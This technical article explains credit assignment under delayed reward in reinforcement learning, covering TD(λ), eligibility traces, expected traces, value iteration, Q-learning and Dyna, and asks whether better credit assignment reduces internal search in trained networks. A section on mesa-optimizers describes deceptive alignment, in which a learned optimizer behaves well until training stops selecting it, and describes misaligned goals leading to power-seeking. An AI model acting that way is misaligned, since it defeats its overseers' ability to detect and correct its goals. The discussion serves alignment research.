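# Long-delay credit assignment as an alternative to planning under delayed reward

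## Delayed reward, credit assignment and planning: the terms and the question

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which past actions contributed to a reward, and by how much. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. The problem gets hard when rewards come late. A chess program that receives a single point for winning a game has made dozens of moves by then, and the point doesn't show which ones mattered.

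A learner can deal with delayed reward by planning, which means using knowledge of how the world works to compute where its actions will lead. Or it can wait for the reward and then assign credit to the actions that earned it, across tens, hundreds or thousands of steps. The choice interests people in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, because a system that learns to plan internally may plan towards a goal that nobody gave it. If credit assignment can replace planning, then perhaps training need not produce internal planners.

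### States, returns and values

An agent is a program that, at each step, observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and may return a reward. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a game. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights so that the agent collects more reward.

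More precisely, training tries to raise the expected return. The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from there to the last step T, possibly discounted:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + … + γ^{T−t}·r_T

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 1, a late reward counts in full. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 that is 97 steps away counts for about 3.8, and with γ = 0.9 it counts for about 0.0004. A strongly discounting learner therefore mostly ignores rewards that come after long delays.

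A value function is a learned estimate of the expected return, either from a state, v(s), or from a state and an action, q(s, a). *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes values as a way of turning a signal that depends on the future into one that depends only on the present. An agent with an accurate q can choose well without predicting what will follow, because it only has to compare the q-values of its available actions and take the action with the highest.

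A world model is knowledge of how states follow from earlier states and actions. Researchers call a learning algorithm model-free when it starts without a world model and has no separate module for learning one. The label describes only the algorithm, so the trained network could still contain a world model. Abram Demski's essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* argues that even a value function is somewhat like a model, because it is trained to predict, and differs only in predicting one number instead of the next observation.

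### A key and ninety-six apples

An artificial example shows how delay affects a learner. An episode has 100 steps. At step 3 the agent either takes a key or leaves it, each with probability 1/2. At each of steps 4 to 99 it gets an apple with probability 1/2, whatever it did before, and each apple gives a reward of 5. At step 100 it gets a reward of 10 if it holds the key. Without discounting, the expected return is 250 with the key and 240 without it, so taking the key adds 10.

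The agent has to find this out from returns that consist mostly of apples. Each apple step has a variance of 5² × ½ × ½ = 6.25, and 96 independent steps add up to 600, a standard deviation of about 24.5. If the agent compares one episode with the key and one without, the episode with the key has the lower return more than a third of the time. Averaging helps, slowly. With n episodes for each choice, the difference between the two average returns has a standard error of √(600/n + 600/n) = √(1200/n). The true difference of 10 reaches two standard errors when

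10 = 2·√(1200/n), which gives n = 48.

That is 48 episodes per choice, 96 in all, or 9,600 steps of experience, to learn one yes-or-no fact about a key.

The difficulty here comes from unrelated events during the wait, not from the wait itself. Without the apples, one episode of each kind would show which choice is better, however long the gap. Pignatelli and colleagues describe this difficulty as one of separating lucky outcomes from outcomes that a decision caused. The simplest model-free methods don't attempt this separation. Policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly in proportion to reward, can credit each reward to all the actions that came before it. *The Credit Assignment Problem* explains that good actions still receive more credit in expectation. The estimate is far noisier, though. A learner that knew to compare only the reward at step 100 would see 10 against 0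 and need no further episodes. Credit assignment methods, from TD(λ) onwards, are attempts to get closer to that without telling the learner which rewards to compare.

### Learning from the past and deciding in the present

In the key example, delay creates a learning problem because the agent must work out which past action led to the reward. Once it has done so, no other problem remains. Step 3 looks the same in every episode, so the agent can store the rule "take the key" as a single number and follow it without considering step 100 or knowing that it exists.

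Suppose instead that the key lies in a maze whose walls change every episode, and that some wrong turns permanently shut a door. The agent may know that keys are worth 10 and still not know whether to turn left. This is a decision problem, in which the agent must choose what to do now in a situation it may never have seen. Credit for this maze arrives only after the episode ends, too late to guide that turn. To choose correctly on the first attempt, the agent needs a policy or value function that generalizes from earlier mazes, or it needs to plan.

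Discussions of "long-horizon tasks" tend to conflate long delays with the need for planning, but a task can have either without the other. The key episode has a delay of 97 steps and nothing to plan. A mate-in-two chess problem has hardly any delay, but a player who has never seen the position may well have to calculate.

Planning can also happen at different times. A program with a world model can compute the consequences of actions in many states during training and store the results as values or as weights of the policy. When the agent later acts, it only looks up the stored results. In planning at decision time, the program starts from its current state, works out several continuations, compares them, plays the best and discards the rest, as chess engines do. Internal search is decision-time planning inside a trained system, where the system itself generates candidate action sequences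 and compares them. In the case that worries alignment researchers, the search emerged during training because it helped, without any programmer writing it.

### Mesa-optimizers and the conditions that favour them

The vocabulary for this worry comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Behaviour alone does not make something an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the search for a good shape. Training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through network weights. The paper calls it the base optimizer and its criterion, such as expected return, the base objective. If the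 trained network also runs an optimization process, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it optimizes for, the mesa-objective, may differ from the base objective.

The difference can stay hidden throughout training. In one of the paper's examples, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the agent is then placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may navigate skilfully to the wrong thing. An agent that had only learned habits would more likely fail to navigate in a new place. Search matters for safety because an agent that searches can remain competent in a new place while pursuing the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a worse case, deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer models the training process that is selecting it for a particular objective and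 behaves accordingly until the selection stops. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) likewise describes how policies could learn to plan towards internally represented goals, and how misaligned goals of broad scope could lead to unwanted power-seeking.

Hubinger and colleagues offer theoretical considerations, but no experiments, on when to expect a trained network to search. They hypothesize that reaching a given level of performance always takes some minimum amount of optimization, which they measure in bits, with each bit halving the set of policies still under consideration. Training can do this optimization in advance by tuning heuristics, or the trained network can do it at run time by searching. Which is better depends mainly on how varied the environment is.

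Their toy model has N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy. Training has P bits of optimization to spend. Producing a network that can do x bits of search at runtime costs f(x) of them, and the remainder has to spread over all N situations, whereas the network can direct its whole search at whichever situation it is in. If training maximizes the optimization applied to each situation, it chooses

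x* = argmax_x [ (P − f(x))/N + x ], subject to f(x) ≤ P.

When the budget is not the limit, setting the derivative to zero gives f′(x*) = N. It is best to add search until one more bit would use as many training bits as there are situations. If f(x) = x² and P = 1000, values chosen only for illustration, the best mix for N = 2 is 1 bit of search and 499.5 bits of tuned heuristics per situation. For N = 60, it is 30 bits of search and fewer than 2 bits of heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model rests on questionable simplifications, but it makes exact their main claim that variety favours search.

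The other conditions on their list concern the size and shape of the solution. A search procedure that can solve any maze may have a shorter description than the list of turns through one long maze, so training with a bias towards simple solutions may find the search procedure even when that maze is the only one used in training. Penalizing running time instead favours heuristics worked out in advance. Large networks have room for more algorithms, and networks with memory can spread a long computation over many steps. Tasks that require predicting people may also favour search, since people themselves search. Reachability can count against search, because training moves in small steps, each of which has to improve the score at least roughly, and a half-built planner may be useless. Finally, programmers can reduce the need for an internal search by restricting the tasks or building in a search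 procedure by hand.

Delay of reward is not on the list, but it appears later in the paper, in a passage about which objective a mesa-optimizer will have. In the example there, a button always switches on a lamp after ten seconds, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent that maximizes button presses behaves identically to one that maximizes lamplight, although the ten-second gap does in principle reveal that the reward comes from the lamp.

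### From long delays to internal search

Others have nonetheless drawn the inference, and Hubinger himself has more or less drawn it too. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, he argues that influencing the world over long horizons requires acting as a coherent agent that optimizes for long-term goals, so enough reinforcement learning on long-horizon tasks will probably create such agents. Early in 2024 he had put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 20 to 25 percent, the highest of his three routes to misalignment. In the 2025 essay he still called it the most concerning, but said it had hardly shown up yet because developers had done little training of that kind. Joe Carlsmith, in his report *Scheming AIs*, also thinks that longer episodes and deliberate long-horizon training affect how likely a system is to acquire goals that reach beyond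 the episode, though he is asking how far the goals reach, not whether the system searches.

Hubinger's example is an AI that runs a company. Its reward would come late, but it would also constantly face new situations and have to make long chains of interdependent decisions. By the 2019 paper's reasoning, the variety of situations is enough to favour search, and it is not obvious that the delay adds anything. The key example has only the delay, and search does not help with it.

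A more direct argument is that when reward is rare and late, training gives the network little guidance along the way, and a network with its own measure of progress could use it to guide its actions in the meantime. Credit assignment would weaken the pressure to develop such a measure, because the intermediate guidance would then come from outside the network.

The toy model gives a reason not to assume that a better learning signal means less search. Late and noisy reward most naturally enters the model as a smaller P, because each training step then teaches less. But P does not appear in f′(x*) = N. With the illustrative numbers and N = 20, training settles on 10 bits of search whether P is 500 or 1000. With N = 60, the budget limits search at P = 500, and raising P to 1000 increases search from about 22 bits to 30. Hubinger and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and a toy model is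 only weak evidence for it.

### Removed, moved, or easier to learn

Credit assignment might remove the pressure on a trained system to search internally. If so, when two networks reach the same score on the same task, the one trained with much better credit assignment should search less. Extra computing time before it acts should help it little, and its internal activity should show no sign of comparing alternative futures. On problems unlike those in training, it should do only as well as its stored values and habits generalize. The plain key task fits this picture, if only because it never required search.

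Alternatively, the search might move, so that something still computes the consequences of actions, but outside the network's internal computation at decision time. The training process could work out values and store them, or an auxiliary network could predict returns and assign credit. A language model could search in the text it writes before it answers, trying one approach and dropping it for another. Someone who examined only the network's internal activity might then report that the search was gone. If the search has moved, performance depends on its new location. For example, if a language model that searches in text is not allowed to write that text, either its answers get worse or it has to learn to search internally.

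The remaining possibility is that good credit assignment makes internal search easier to learn. A planner is hard to build through small weight changes, and training can strengthen its parts only if they get credit for a reward that may come many steps later. Better credit assignment makes that more likely. Hubinger and colleagues describe a related effect with proxies, which are nearby goals that stand in for a distant one. A child that cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child that dislikes pain can avoid stubbing its toe without that calculation. They argue that when training has already established which nearby things are worth having, a mesa-optimizer can spend more of its computation on making better plans. A value function that reaches back across a long delay has much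 the same effect, because a search that can stop after five steps and use a good estimate takes far less computation than one that has to run to step 100. In that case, the network with better credit assignment would gain more from extra time to think and show signs of planning earlier in training. Algorithms without a built-in planner can evidently produce something of this sort. FAR AI, a research group, describes a network that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban through model-free training as a mesa-optimizer.

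## Eligibility traces and the two views of TD(λ), from 1972

The eligibility trace began as a hypothesis about neurons. Klopf (1972), in *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*, a report for the US Air Force, proposed that every neuron acts like a hedonist, with excitation as pleasure and inhibition as pain. When a neuron fires, the synapses whose activity led up to the firing become eligible to change. If more excitation follows within a few seconds, the eligible excitatory synapses get stronger, and if inhibition follows, the eligible inhibitory ones do. Klopf took the timing from experiments on Pavlovian conditioning, where a delay of about 400 milliseconds works best and one of more than a few seconds has no effect. (Experiments on eligibility at real synapses came decades later and have their own section.) In this scheme, a synapse needs only a fading trace of its recent activity, and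 no part of the system has to work out the consequences of firing beforehand.

*Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) showed how two such elements could learn to balance a pole hinged to a movable cart by pushing the cart. The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* by Sutton and Barto (2018), is dedicated to Klopf.

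One of the two elements, the adaptive critic, learned to make predictions. Sutton (1988) set out to explain why that kind of learning worked in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*. His example is a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. The conventional method waits until Saturday and compares each forecast with the weather. If the forecast is 50 percent on Monday and 75 percent on Tuesday, a temporal-difference (TD) method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is made.

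The error in Monday's forecast is the sum of the daily changes that follow it, ending with the change from Friday's forecast to the actual weather. A program can therefore compute the correction to Monday's forecast one day at a time, as long as it keeps a running sum of how each weight affected the forecasts so far. Sutton proved that if forecasts are linear in the weights and the weights change only at the end of the week, the total change is the same as under the older Widrow–Hoff rule, which waits for the outcome. He then made older forecasts receive less of each correction, by a factor λ between 0 and 1 for every step back, and called the result TD(λ). He said he chose this way of fading over others because a program can update the running sum from its last value, without storing the past.

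### Two ways to compute the same update

For an agent that collects rewards along the way, the change in prediction becomes the TD error:

δ_t = r_t + γ·v(s_{t+1}) − v(s_t)

It compares the estimate at step t with a slightly better-informed one, made of the reward at step t and the estimate for the next state. The value after the last step, T, counts as zero. A learner that moves v(s_t) towards r_t + γ·v(s_{t+1}) is bootstrapping, because it updates one estimate towards another. It could also wait for n rewards before falling back on an estimate, which gives the n-step return:

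G_t^(n) = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + … + γ^{n−1}·r_{t+n−1} + γ^n·v(s_{t+n})

A larger n means less reliance on estimates that may be wrong, but more noise from whatever happens in those n steps. The λ-return is an average over all n:

G_t^λ = (1 − λ)·[G_t^(1) + λ·G_t^(2) + … + λ^{T−t−1}·G_t^(T−t)] + λ^{T−t}·G_t

The weights on the n-step returns add up to 1. With λ = 0 only the one-step return counts, and with λ = 1 only the full return G_t does. In the forward view of TD(λ), the learner changes v(s_t) by α·[G_t^λ − v(s_t)], where α is the step size and G_t^λ is the λ-return, the weighted average of these returns. It can't make this change until it has received the rewards after step t.

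The backward view uses no later rewards. The learner keeps one number for each state, the accumulating trace. At every step it multiplies all traces by γλ and adds 1 to the trace of the current state, so that

e_t(s) = γλ·e_{t−1}(s) + 1 if s is the current state, and γλ·e_{t−1}(s) otherwise.

It then changes every state's value by α·δ_t·e_t(s).

To see that the two views agree, hold v fixed until the episode ends. After one reward, the λ-return either stops at the estimate, with weight 1 − λ, or goes on:

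G_t^λ = r_t + γ·[(1 − λ)·v(s_{t+1}) + λ·G_{t+1}^λ]

Subtracting v(s_t) from both sides and regrouping gives

G_t^λ − v(s_t) = δ_t + γλ·[G_{t+1}^λ − v(s_{t+1})].

The bracket is the left-hand side one step later. Substituting it into itself until the episode runs out gives

G_t^λ − v(s_t) = δ_t + γλ·δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²·δ_{t+2} + … + (γλ)^{T−t}·δ_T.

The forward view adds up one such line for each visit to a state s. In that total, the TD error δ_k appears once for every visit at or before step k, multiplied by γλ to the power of the number of steps since that visit. These factors sum to e_k(s), so the total change is α times the sum of δ_k·e_k(s) over all k, which is what the backward view computes.

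For example, in a three-step episode the agent passes through states A, B and C, whose current values are 1, 2 and 4, and gets a reward of 10 at C and nothing before. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the product γλ is 0.45.

| Step | State | Reward | TD error | Trace of A | Trace of B | Trace of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0.9·2 − 1 = 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 0.9·4 − 2 = 1.6 | 0.45 | 1 | 0 |
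| 3 | C | 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0.2025 | 0.45 | 1 |

In the backward view, A's total is 0.8·1 + 1.6·0.45 + 6·0.2025 = 2.735. In the forward view, A's one-step return is 1.8, its two-step return is 3.24 and its full return is 8.1. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the λ-return is 3.735, which is 2.735 above A's old value of 1. The totals for B and C also match, at 4.3 and 6. With α = 0.1, the values of A, B and C rise to 1.2735, 2.43 and 4.6.

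### Updating before the episode is over

The proof treats the v(s_{t+1}) in δ_t and the v(s_{t+1}) in δ_{t+1} as the same number, but in practice TD(λ) changes the values at every step, so the two may differ. *True Online Temporal-Difference Learning* (van Seijen, Mahmood and colleagues, 2015) proves that the two views still agree if every state has its own table entry and no state recurs within an episode, as in the episode through A, B and C.

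The simplest case in which accumulating traces overshoot has a single state that recurs until the episode ends with a reward of 1. Let γ = λ = 1, the starting value be 0, α be 0.5 and the number of visits be three. When the reward arrives, the trace is 3 and the value jumps to 0.5 × 3 × 1 = 1.5, although no return exceeds 1. This update adds three corrections, all calculated from the old value of 0. Three successive updates, each starting from the previous result, would have given 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The discrepancy becomes negligible as α goes to zero, but small steps also slow learning.

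To define the right answer in the middle of an episode, van Seijen and colleagues introduce an online forward view. At each new step the learner goes back to its initial values and redoes the update of every state visited so far, in order, using λ-returns cut off at the present. This works but costs more with every step. True online TD(λ) arrives at exactly the same values at a fixed cost per step. It assumes that v is linear, v(s) = θ·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of features of the state and θ the weights. With φ_t for φ(s_t), the updates are

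e_t = γλ·e_{t−1} + φ_t − αγλ·(e_{t−1}·φ_t)·φ_t

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + α·δ_t·e_t + α·(θ_t·φ_t − θ_{t−1}·φ_t)·(e_t − φ_t).

The last term of each line is new. In the trace, it reduces how much repeated visits add. In the weight update, it corrects for changes in the current state's estimate since the previous step. In the one-state case, the trace now goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 instead of 1, 2, 3, and 0.5 × 1.75 gives the desired 0.875. In experiments on random processes, a prosthetic arm and an Atari game, van Seijen and colleagues found that the new version was often faster than the ordinary ones and never slower.

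The exactness doesn't carry over to neural networks. *Effective Multi-step Temporal-Difference Learning* (2016) locates the reason in the derivation, which needs the gradient of the value to be independent of the weights. Elelimy and White (2026), in *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add that step sizes which differ between weights have to go inside the trace, and that those of Adam, a very common optimizer, have no online backward view at all. Traces have been rare in deep reinforcement learning anyway, since most programs store their experience in a buffer and learn from samples of it. They are now returning in programs that learn from each step once and discard it, and *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results often comparable to those of programs with buffers. (Versions for language models belong to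 a later section.)

### Recorded futures and imagined ones

The forward view of TD(λ) uses only past experience, although its name suggests foresight. Lecture notes by Kang repeat an image from Sutton and Barto's textbook, in which the learner rides the stream of states and looks forward from each one to decide on its update. The learner can do this only after it has visited those states. The λ-return of A above, for example, uses a 10 that the agent has already received. It has no term for an action the agent might have taken at A but didn't, and a planner needs such terms to compare alternatives. The equivalence proof therefore connects two ways of processing a record, neither of which is planning.

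A learner that uses traces ends up with the same weights as one that looks forward from A, if "looking forward" means reading the rest of the record. The trace itself depends only on the past. In the table, the traces at step 2 are 0.45 for A and 1 for B, and they would be the same if C were about to give a reward of −10 or if the agent were about to enter some other state. The learner gets information about the future only afterwards, through the TD errors, and only about the continuation that took place, so an agent standing at A in front of two doors can't use its trace to choose between them.

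The values are a better candidate for foresight, because the v(s_{t+1}) in a TD error is a prediction. Repeated updates pass these predictions from state to state during training, which does some of a planner's work, as the next section discusses.

The trace is part of the training procedure. If a programmer deletes it after training, the agent acts just as before, so the trace can't be carrying out a search that the network no longer does. We still can't tell from this what the network has learned. In a neural network, the trace has one entry per weight and holds a fading sum of gradients, so it gives credit to any weights that influenced earlier estimates, including any that belong to a circuit that compares possible futures.

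### The key again

In the key example, the agent takes or leaves a key at step 3, collects apples at random for 96 steps, and receives a reward of 10 at step 100 if it has the key. If nothing the agent observes after step 3 shows whether it has the key, its value estimates for later steps are the same with or without it, so credit can reach step 3 only through the trace.

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the trace is multiplied by 0.891 at each step, so after 97 steps it has shrunk to 0.891^97, or about 0.000014. The reward of 10 therefore adds 0.00014 to the credit for taking the key. Almost all the shrinkage comes from λ, since discounting alone would reduce the trace only to 0.99^97, or 0.377.

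With γ = λ = 1, nothing decays, so the full 10 reaches step 3, along with the reward from every apple in between. The TD errors from step 3 onwards add up to the whole return minus the old estimate, so the agent is again comparing returns with a standard deviation of 24.5. It needs 48 episodes per choice, the same number as simple averaging.

One might hope for a compromise in which the trace fades enough to quiet the apples but not enough to lose the key. The same two-standard-error calculation as before shows that there isn't one:

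| γ | λ | Credit from the reward of 10 | Standard deviation from apples | Episodes needed per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 24.5 | 48 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 3.8 | 16.2 | about 148 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.00014 | 4.9 | about 10 billion |

Every apple lies closer to step 3 than the reward does, so fading always weakens the reward more than it weakens the noise from the apples. Geometric fading is a reasonable choice when causes tend to be recent, but here the cause is the oldest event that matters. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023), which proposes a different method of credit assignment, also describes the trace as favoring recent events and calls it badly inadequate for problems of modern size.

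If the agent can see that it has the key, "step 99 with the key" and "step 99 without it" are different states with different values, and credit can also travel by bootstrapping. For such states, λ affects how fast the agent learns the right values, but not whether it eventually learns them. Learning can still be very slow. With λ = 0, credit moves back one step per episode, so it first reaches step 3 in the 98th episode with the key, after the learner has multiplied it by the step size 98 times. With α = 0.1, the first credit to reach step 3 from the reward of 10 is 10⁻⁹⁷. The paper on RUDDER, a later method that moves late rewards to earlier steps, contains a proof that TD learning corrects its bias exponentially slowly in the length of the delay. The apples also still add noise. Without discounting, and with separate values for having and not having the key, the estimates settle on averages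 of the same noisy returns.

If the agent relies on a recurrent network to remember the key, the trace must also account for how earlier inputs shaped the network's memory. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) combines traces with a method that computes this influence as the agent acts. When memory tasks were made longer, the combination still assigned credit at lengths where networks with single-step gradients failed.

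### States that could have led here

A trace gives credit only to the route the agent took. Suppose a key opens a door and there is an unexpected reward behind it. With a trace, the learner raises the value of picking up that key, but not of picking up a spare key that would have opened the same door. van Hasselt, Madjiheurem and colleagues (2020), in *Expected Eligibility Traces*, try to credit both. They replace the trace with its average over all the ways of arriving at the current state:

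z(s) = E[e_t | s_t = s]

A second estimator learns the expected trace z by moving its output for the current state towards the ordinary trace at each step. The value update becomes α·δ_t·z(s_t), and the algorithm is called ET(λ). In one test, an agent moved randomly down or right through a grid, with a 20 percent chance of a reward at the far corner. When the first reward came, in the seventh episode, one-step TD changed the value of a single state, and TD(λ) changed the values along that episode's path. ET(λ) also changed the values along the paths of earlier, unrewarded episodes. In another test, many parallel chains of states led to the same final state. TD(λ)'s error grew with the number of chains, and ET(λ) did much better. Expected traces also sped up learning on the Atari games Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, though van Hasselt and colleagues did not aim for competitive scores.

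They also prove that the update has the same average as that of TD(λ) and the same or lower variance. The proof requires the current state to contain everything relevant to what comes next, so that, given the state, the TD error doesn't depend on the route taken. Any reduction in variance comes entirely from averaging over routes, which doesn't help in the key example. If the agent can see the key, every route to "step 100 with the key" includes taking it at step 3, so there is nothing to average. The factor of 0.000014 also remains, because averaging faded traces doesn't make them stronger. If the agent can't see the key, the requirement fails and expected traces make learning worse. Half of the routes to step 100 include taking the key and half don't, so z divides the credit for the 10 equally between taking it and leaving it, and the agent learns nothing about the key.

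For cases like this van Hasselt and colleagues provide a mixture,

y_t = (1 − η)·z(s_t) + η·(γλ·y_{t−1} + ∇v(s_t)),

where ∇v(s_t) is the gradient of the current value with respect to the weights, which for a table is simply the 1 that the ordinary trace adds. Setting η = 1 gives back TD(λ), and η = 0 gives the pure expected trace. *Selective Credit Assignment* (2022) calls these extremes factual and counterfactual credit.

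The word "counterfactual" raises the question of whether expected traces use a model of the world, since the learner must know something about how states follow one another to know which other states could have led to the current one. van Hasselt and colleagues grant that expected traces are a model "in some sense". But they stress that z concerns the past, contains accumulated gradients rather than a full account of the transitions, and spreads credit in one update where an ordinary model would need many. Pignatelli and colleagues nevertheless list the paper among works that use planning to express credit.

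For a table of states, z does contain more than van Hasselt and colleagues' description suggests. Let B be the matrix of backward probabilities, whose entries give the chance that the agent was in one state a step before it was in another. The table of expected traces is then

Z = I + γλ·B + (γλ)²·B² + … = (I − γλ·B)^{−1},

and anyone who has Z can solve for B = (I − Z^{−1})/(γλ). The exact one-step transitions are all in there, in reverse. This is a world model by any reasonable definition, although it covers only what happens under the agent's current policy and goes out of date when the policy changes. In the Atari experiments z had to adapt quickly for the method to work well.

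Having a model is different from planning with it. ET(λ) never inverts Z, generates no sequences of actions and compares no alternatives. At each step it multiplies z by a TD error, and the agent doesn't use z to choose actions. This kind of credit assignment therefore moves some knowledge of the world into an auxiliary estimator, but it involves no search. With neural networks, even that knowledge is hard to identify, because the Atari version learned expected traces only for the network's last layer, and any backward model it contained was a model of that layer's features.

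## Value backups as search carried out during training, from 1989

A program that repeats one-step TD updates for every state and action eventually reaches the same values a planner would find by looking ahead.

The equation behind this comes from Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s. If an agent always acts as well as possible, the value of a state satisfies

v*(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ·Σ_{s′} P(s′|s, a)·v*(s′) ],

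where r(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, and P(s′|s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next. Value iteration turns the equation into a procedure. It starts from any table of values v_0 and computes, for every state,

v_{k+1}(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ·Σ_{s′} P(s′|s, a)·v_k(s′) ].

Each such computation is called a backup because it carries value from later states back to an earlier one. A pass through all the states is called a sweep. The table converges to v* when γ is below 1.

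### Sweeps and lookahead

Suppose a planner stores no results. From state s, it looks k steps ahead, takes the best action at each step, averages over chance events, and uses v_0 to evaluate the states where it stops. If L_k(s) is the value it computes, then L_k(s) = v_k(s) for every state s and every k.

The proof is by induction. With k = 0 the planner doesn't look ahead at all, so L_0 = v_0. To look k + 1 steps ahead from s, it tries each action and looks k steps ahead from each state that may follow:

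L_{k+1}(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ·Σ_{s′} P(s′|s, a)·L_k(s′) ].

If L_k equals v_k in every state, the right-hand side is v_{k+1}(s), which completes the inductive step. An agent with the table v_{k−1} therefore only has to look one step ahead to choose the same action as a planner that looks k steps ahead, apart from ties.

On an open grid of 100 by 100 squares with four moves from each square, 20 sweeps take 20 × 10,000 × 4 = 800,000 evaluations of a move. A planner that looks 20 steps ahead and treats every sequence separately needs about 1.5 trillion evaluations for one decision. If it merges sequences that reach the same square after the same number of moves, it needs at most 11,480. But it has to repeat them for each decision, so after about 70 decisions the sweeps have taken less computation. Search has the advantage in chess, because no program can sweep through all the positions, whereas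 a search only has to deal with those reachable from the present one.

### Q-learning

Value iteration needs to know P. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his doctoral thesis in 1989, needs only experience. After each step it makes the update

q(s_t, a_t) ← q(s_t, a_t) + α·[ r_t + γ·max_a q(s_{t+1}, a) − q(s_t, a_t) ].

This update uses the observed next state instead of averaging over all possible next states, and a small step size α averages the results over many visits. Unlike the TD errors in the previous section, it includes values for actions the agent didn't take, because it takes the maximum over all actions available at s_{t+1}. Each update therefore compares the alternatives at one state, and the table accumulates the results.

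In the key example, if the agent can see whether it has the key, one-step Q-learning needs 98 key-holding episodes to carry the final reward back to step 3, as does TD learning with λ = 0. Value iteration needs 98 sweeps, and a planner at step 3 would have to look 98 steps ahead, but both use computation where Q-learning uses new experience. Storing the first key-holding episode can also reduce the experience needed. If the program updates values from the last step of the record to the first with α = 1, the final reward reaches step 3 in one pass, although the rewards from that episode's apples are carried back too.

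### Where learning stops and planning begins

Richard Sutton's Dyna, from 1990, combines learning and planning in one program. Young (2024) describes the version called Dyna-Q in *Leveraging Generic Problem Structure for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. After each real step, the agent uses the observed transition to make a Q-learning update and to improve a model of the environment. It then uses the model to generate imagined transitions from states it has visited before, and makes the same Q-learning update on those. Young calls this background planning, as opposed to planning at decision time.

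The value update is the same whether a transition was real or imagined. Experience replay, which Long-Ji Lin introduced in 1992, further blurs the line between model-free and model-based learning. The agent stores its past transitions in a buffer and learns from random samples of them. Young notes that this buffer is in effect a perfect model of the part of the world the agent has seen, although people usually call the method model-free.

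With linear values the equivalence is exact, as Ronald Parr and colleagues showed in 2008. Let φ_t be the features of the state at step t, and let v(s_t) = θ·φ_t. A linear model predicts the next features as Fφ_t and the reward as b·φ_t, with F and b fitted to the data by least squares. Such a fit leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the features, so substituting the model's predictions for the real data doesn't change this sum:

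Σ_t [ r_t + γ·θ·φ_{t+1} − θ·φ_t ]·φ_t = Σ_t [ b·φ_t + γ·θ·(Fφ_t) − θ·φ_t ]·φ_t.

Planning in the model means finding the θ that makes the bracket on the right zero. The left side is the sum of the one-step TD updates over the data, so TD learning settles at the same θ. In 2015, Harm van Seijen and Sutton proved the stronger result that linear Dyna is exactly equivalent to a form of replay with linear TD learning.

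If replay does so much, it isn't obvious why an agent needs a learned model. In 2019, Hado van Hasselt, Matteo Hessel and John Aslanides argued that a parametric model, such as a neural network, is unlikely to beat replay if the agent only uses it to generate experience from states it has already observed. The standard reply is that a model generalizes to transitions the agent has never seen, but value functions generalize too.

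Young argues that a model can generalize in ways a value function can't. He considers two learners that know a class of deterministic environments and observe the same transitions. The first keeps every environment that fits the transitions and computes the optimal values for each. The second starts with the optimal value functions for all environments in the class and keeps those that satisfy the Bellman equation on the observed transitions. Young proves that the first learner never has more candidate value functions left than the second, and in some cases has fewer by an arbitrarily large factor. If the class contains every possible table of transitions, both learners have the same number left.

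His proof uses a kind of combination lock. In a simpler lock of this kind, the agent presses left or right ten times, and a light shows after each press whether it was correct. The agent gets a reward of 1 only if all ten presses were correct. Suppose the first press is wrong. The lights still reveal the whole combination, so a learner with models has one candidate left out of 1,024. For a learner that only checks values, every state after the mistake is worth 0 under every combination, so the Bellman equation reduces to 0 = 0 whatever the lights show. That learner has ruled out only the combinations that begin with the wrong press, and 512 candidates remain.

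The same thing can happen with the key. Suppose the agent has seen one episode with the key and one without, with no discounting. A model that assumes the key doesn't affect the apples will use one apple rate for both cases, so the value of the key comes out at exactly 10. A linear value function with one weight for the step and one for the key can also represent this value. But if one-step TD learning runs on those two episodes until it converges, the key's weight will be 10 plus the difference between the two apple totals, which is as noisy as comparing the returns directly.

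The theorem assumes that the true environment belongs to the known class and that both learners have the same prior knowledge, and neither assumption can be relied on with neural networks. Still, it suggests that knowledge of how the environment works is of some use even when the agent will act from stored values.

### Planning backwards

A model can also run backwards and predict which states came before the present one. In 2020, Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt, in *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment*, compared the two directions. Their backward model gives the probability of an earlier state and action,

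P(s, a | s′) = d(s)·π(a|s)·P(s′|s, a) / d(s′),

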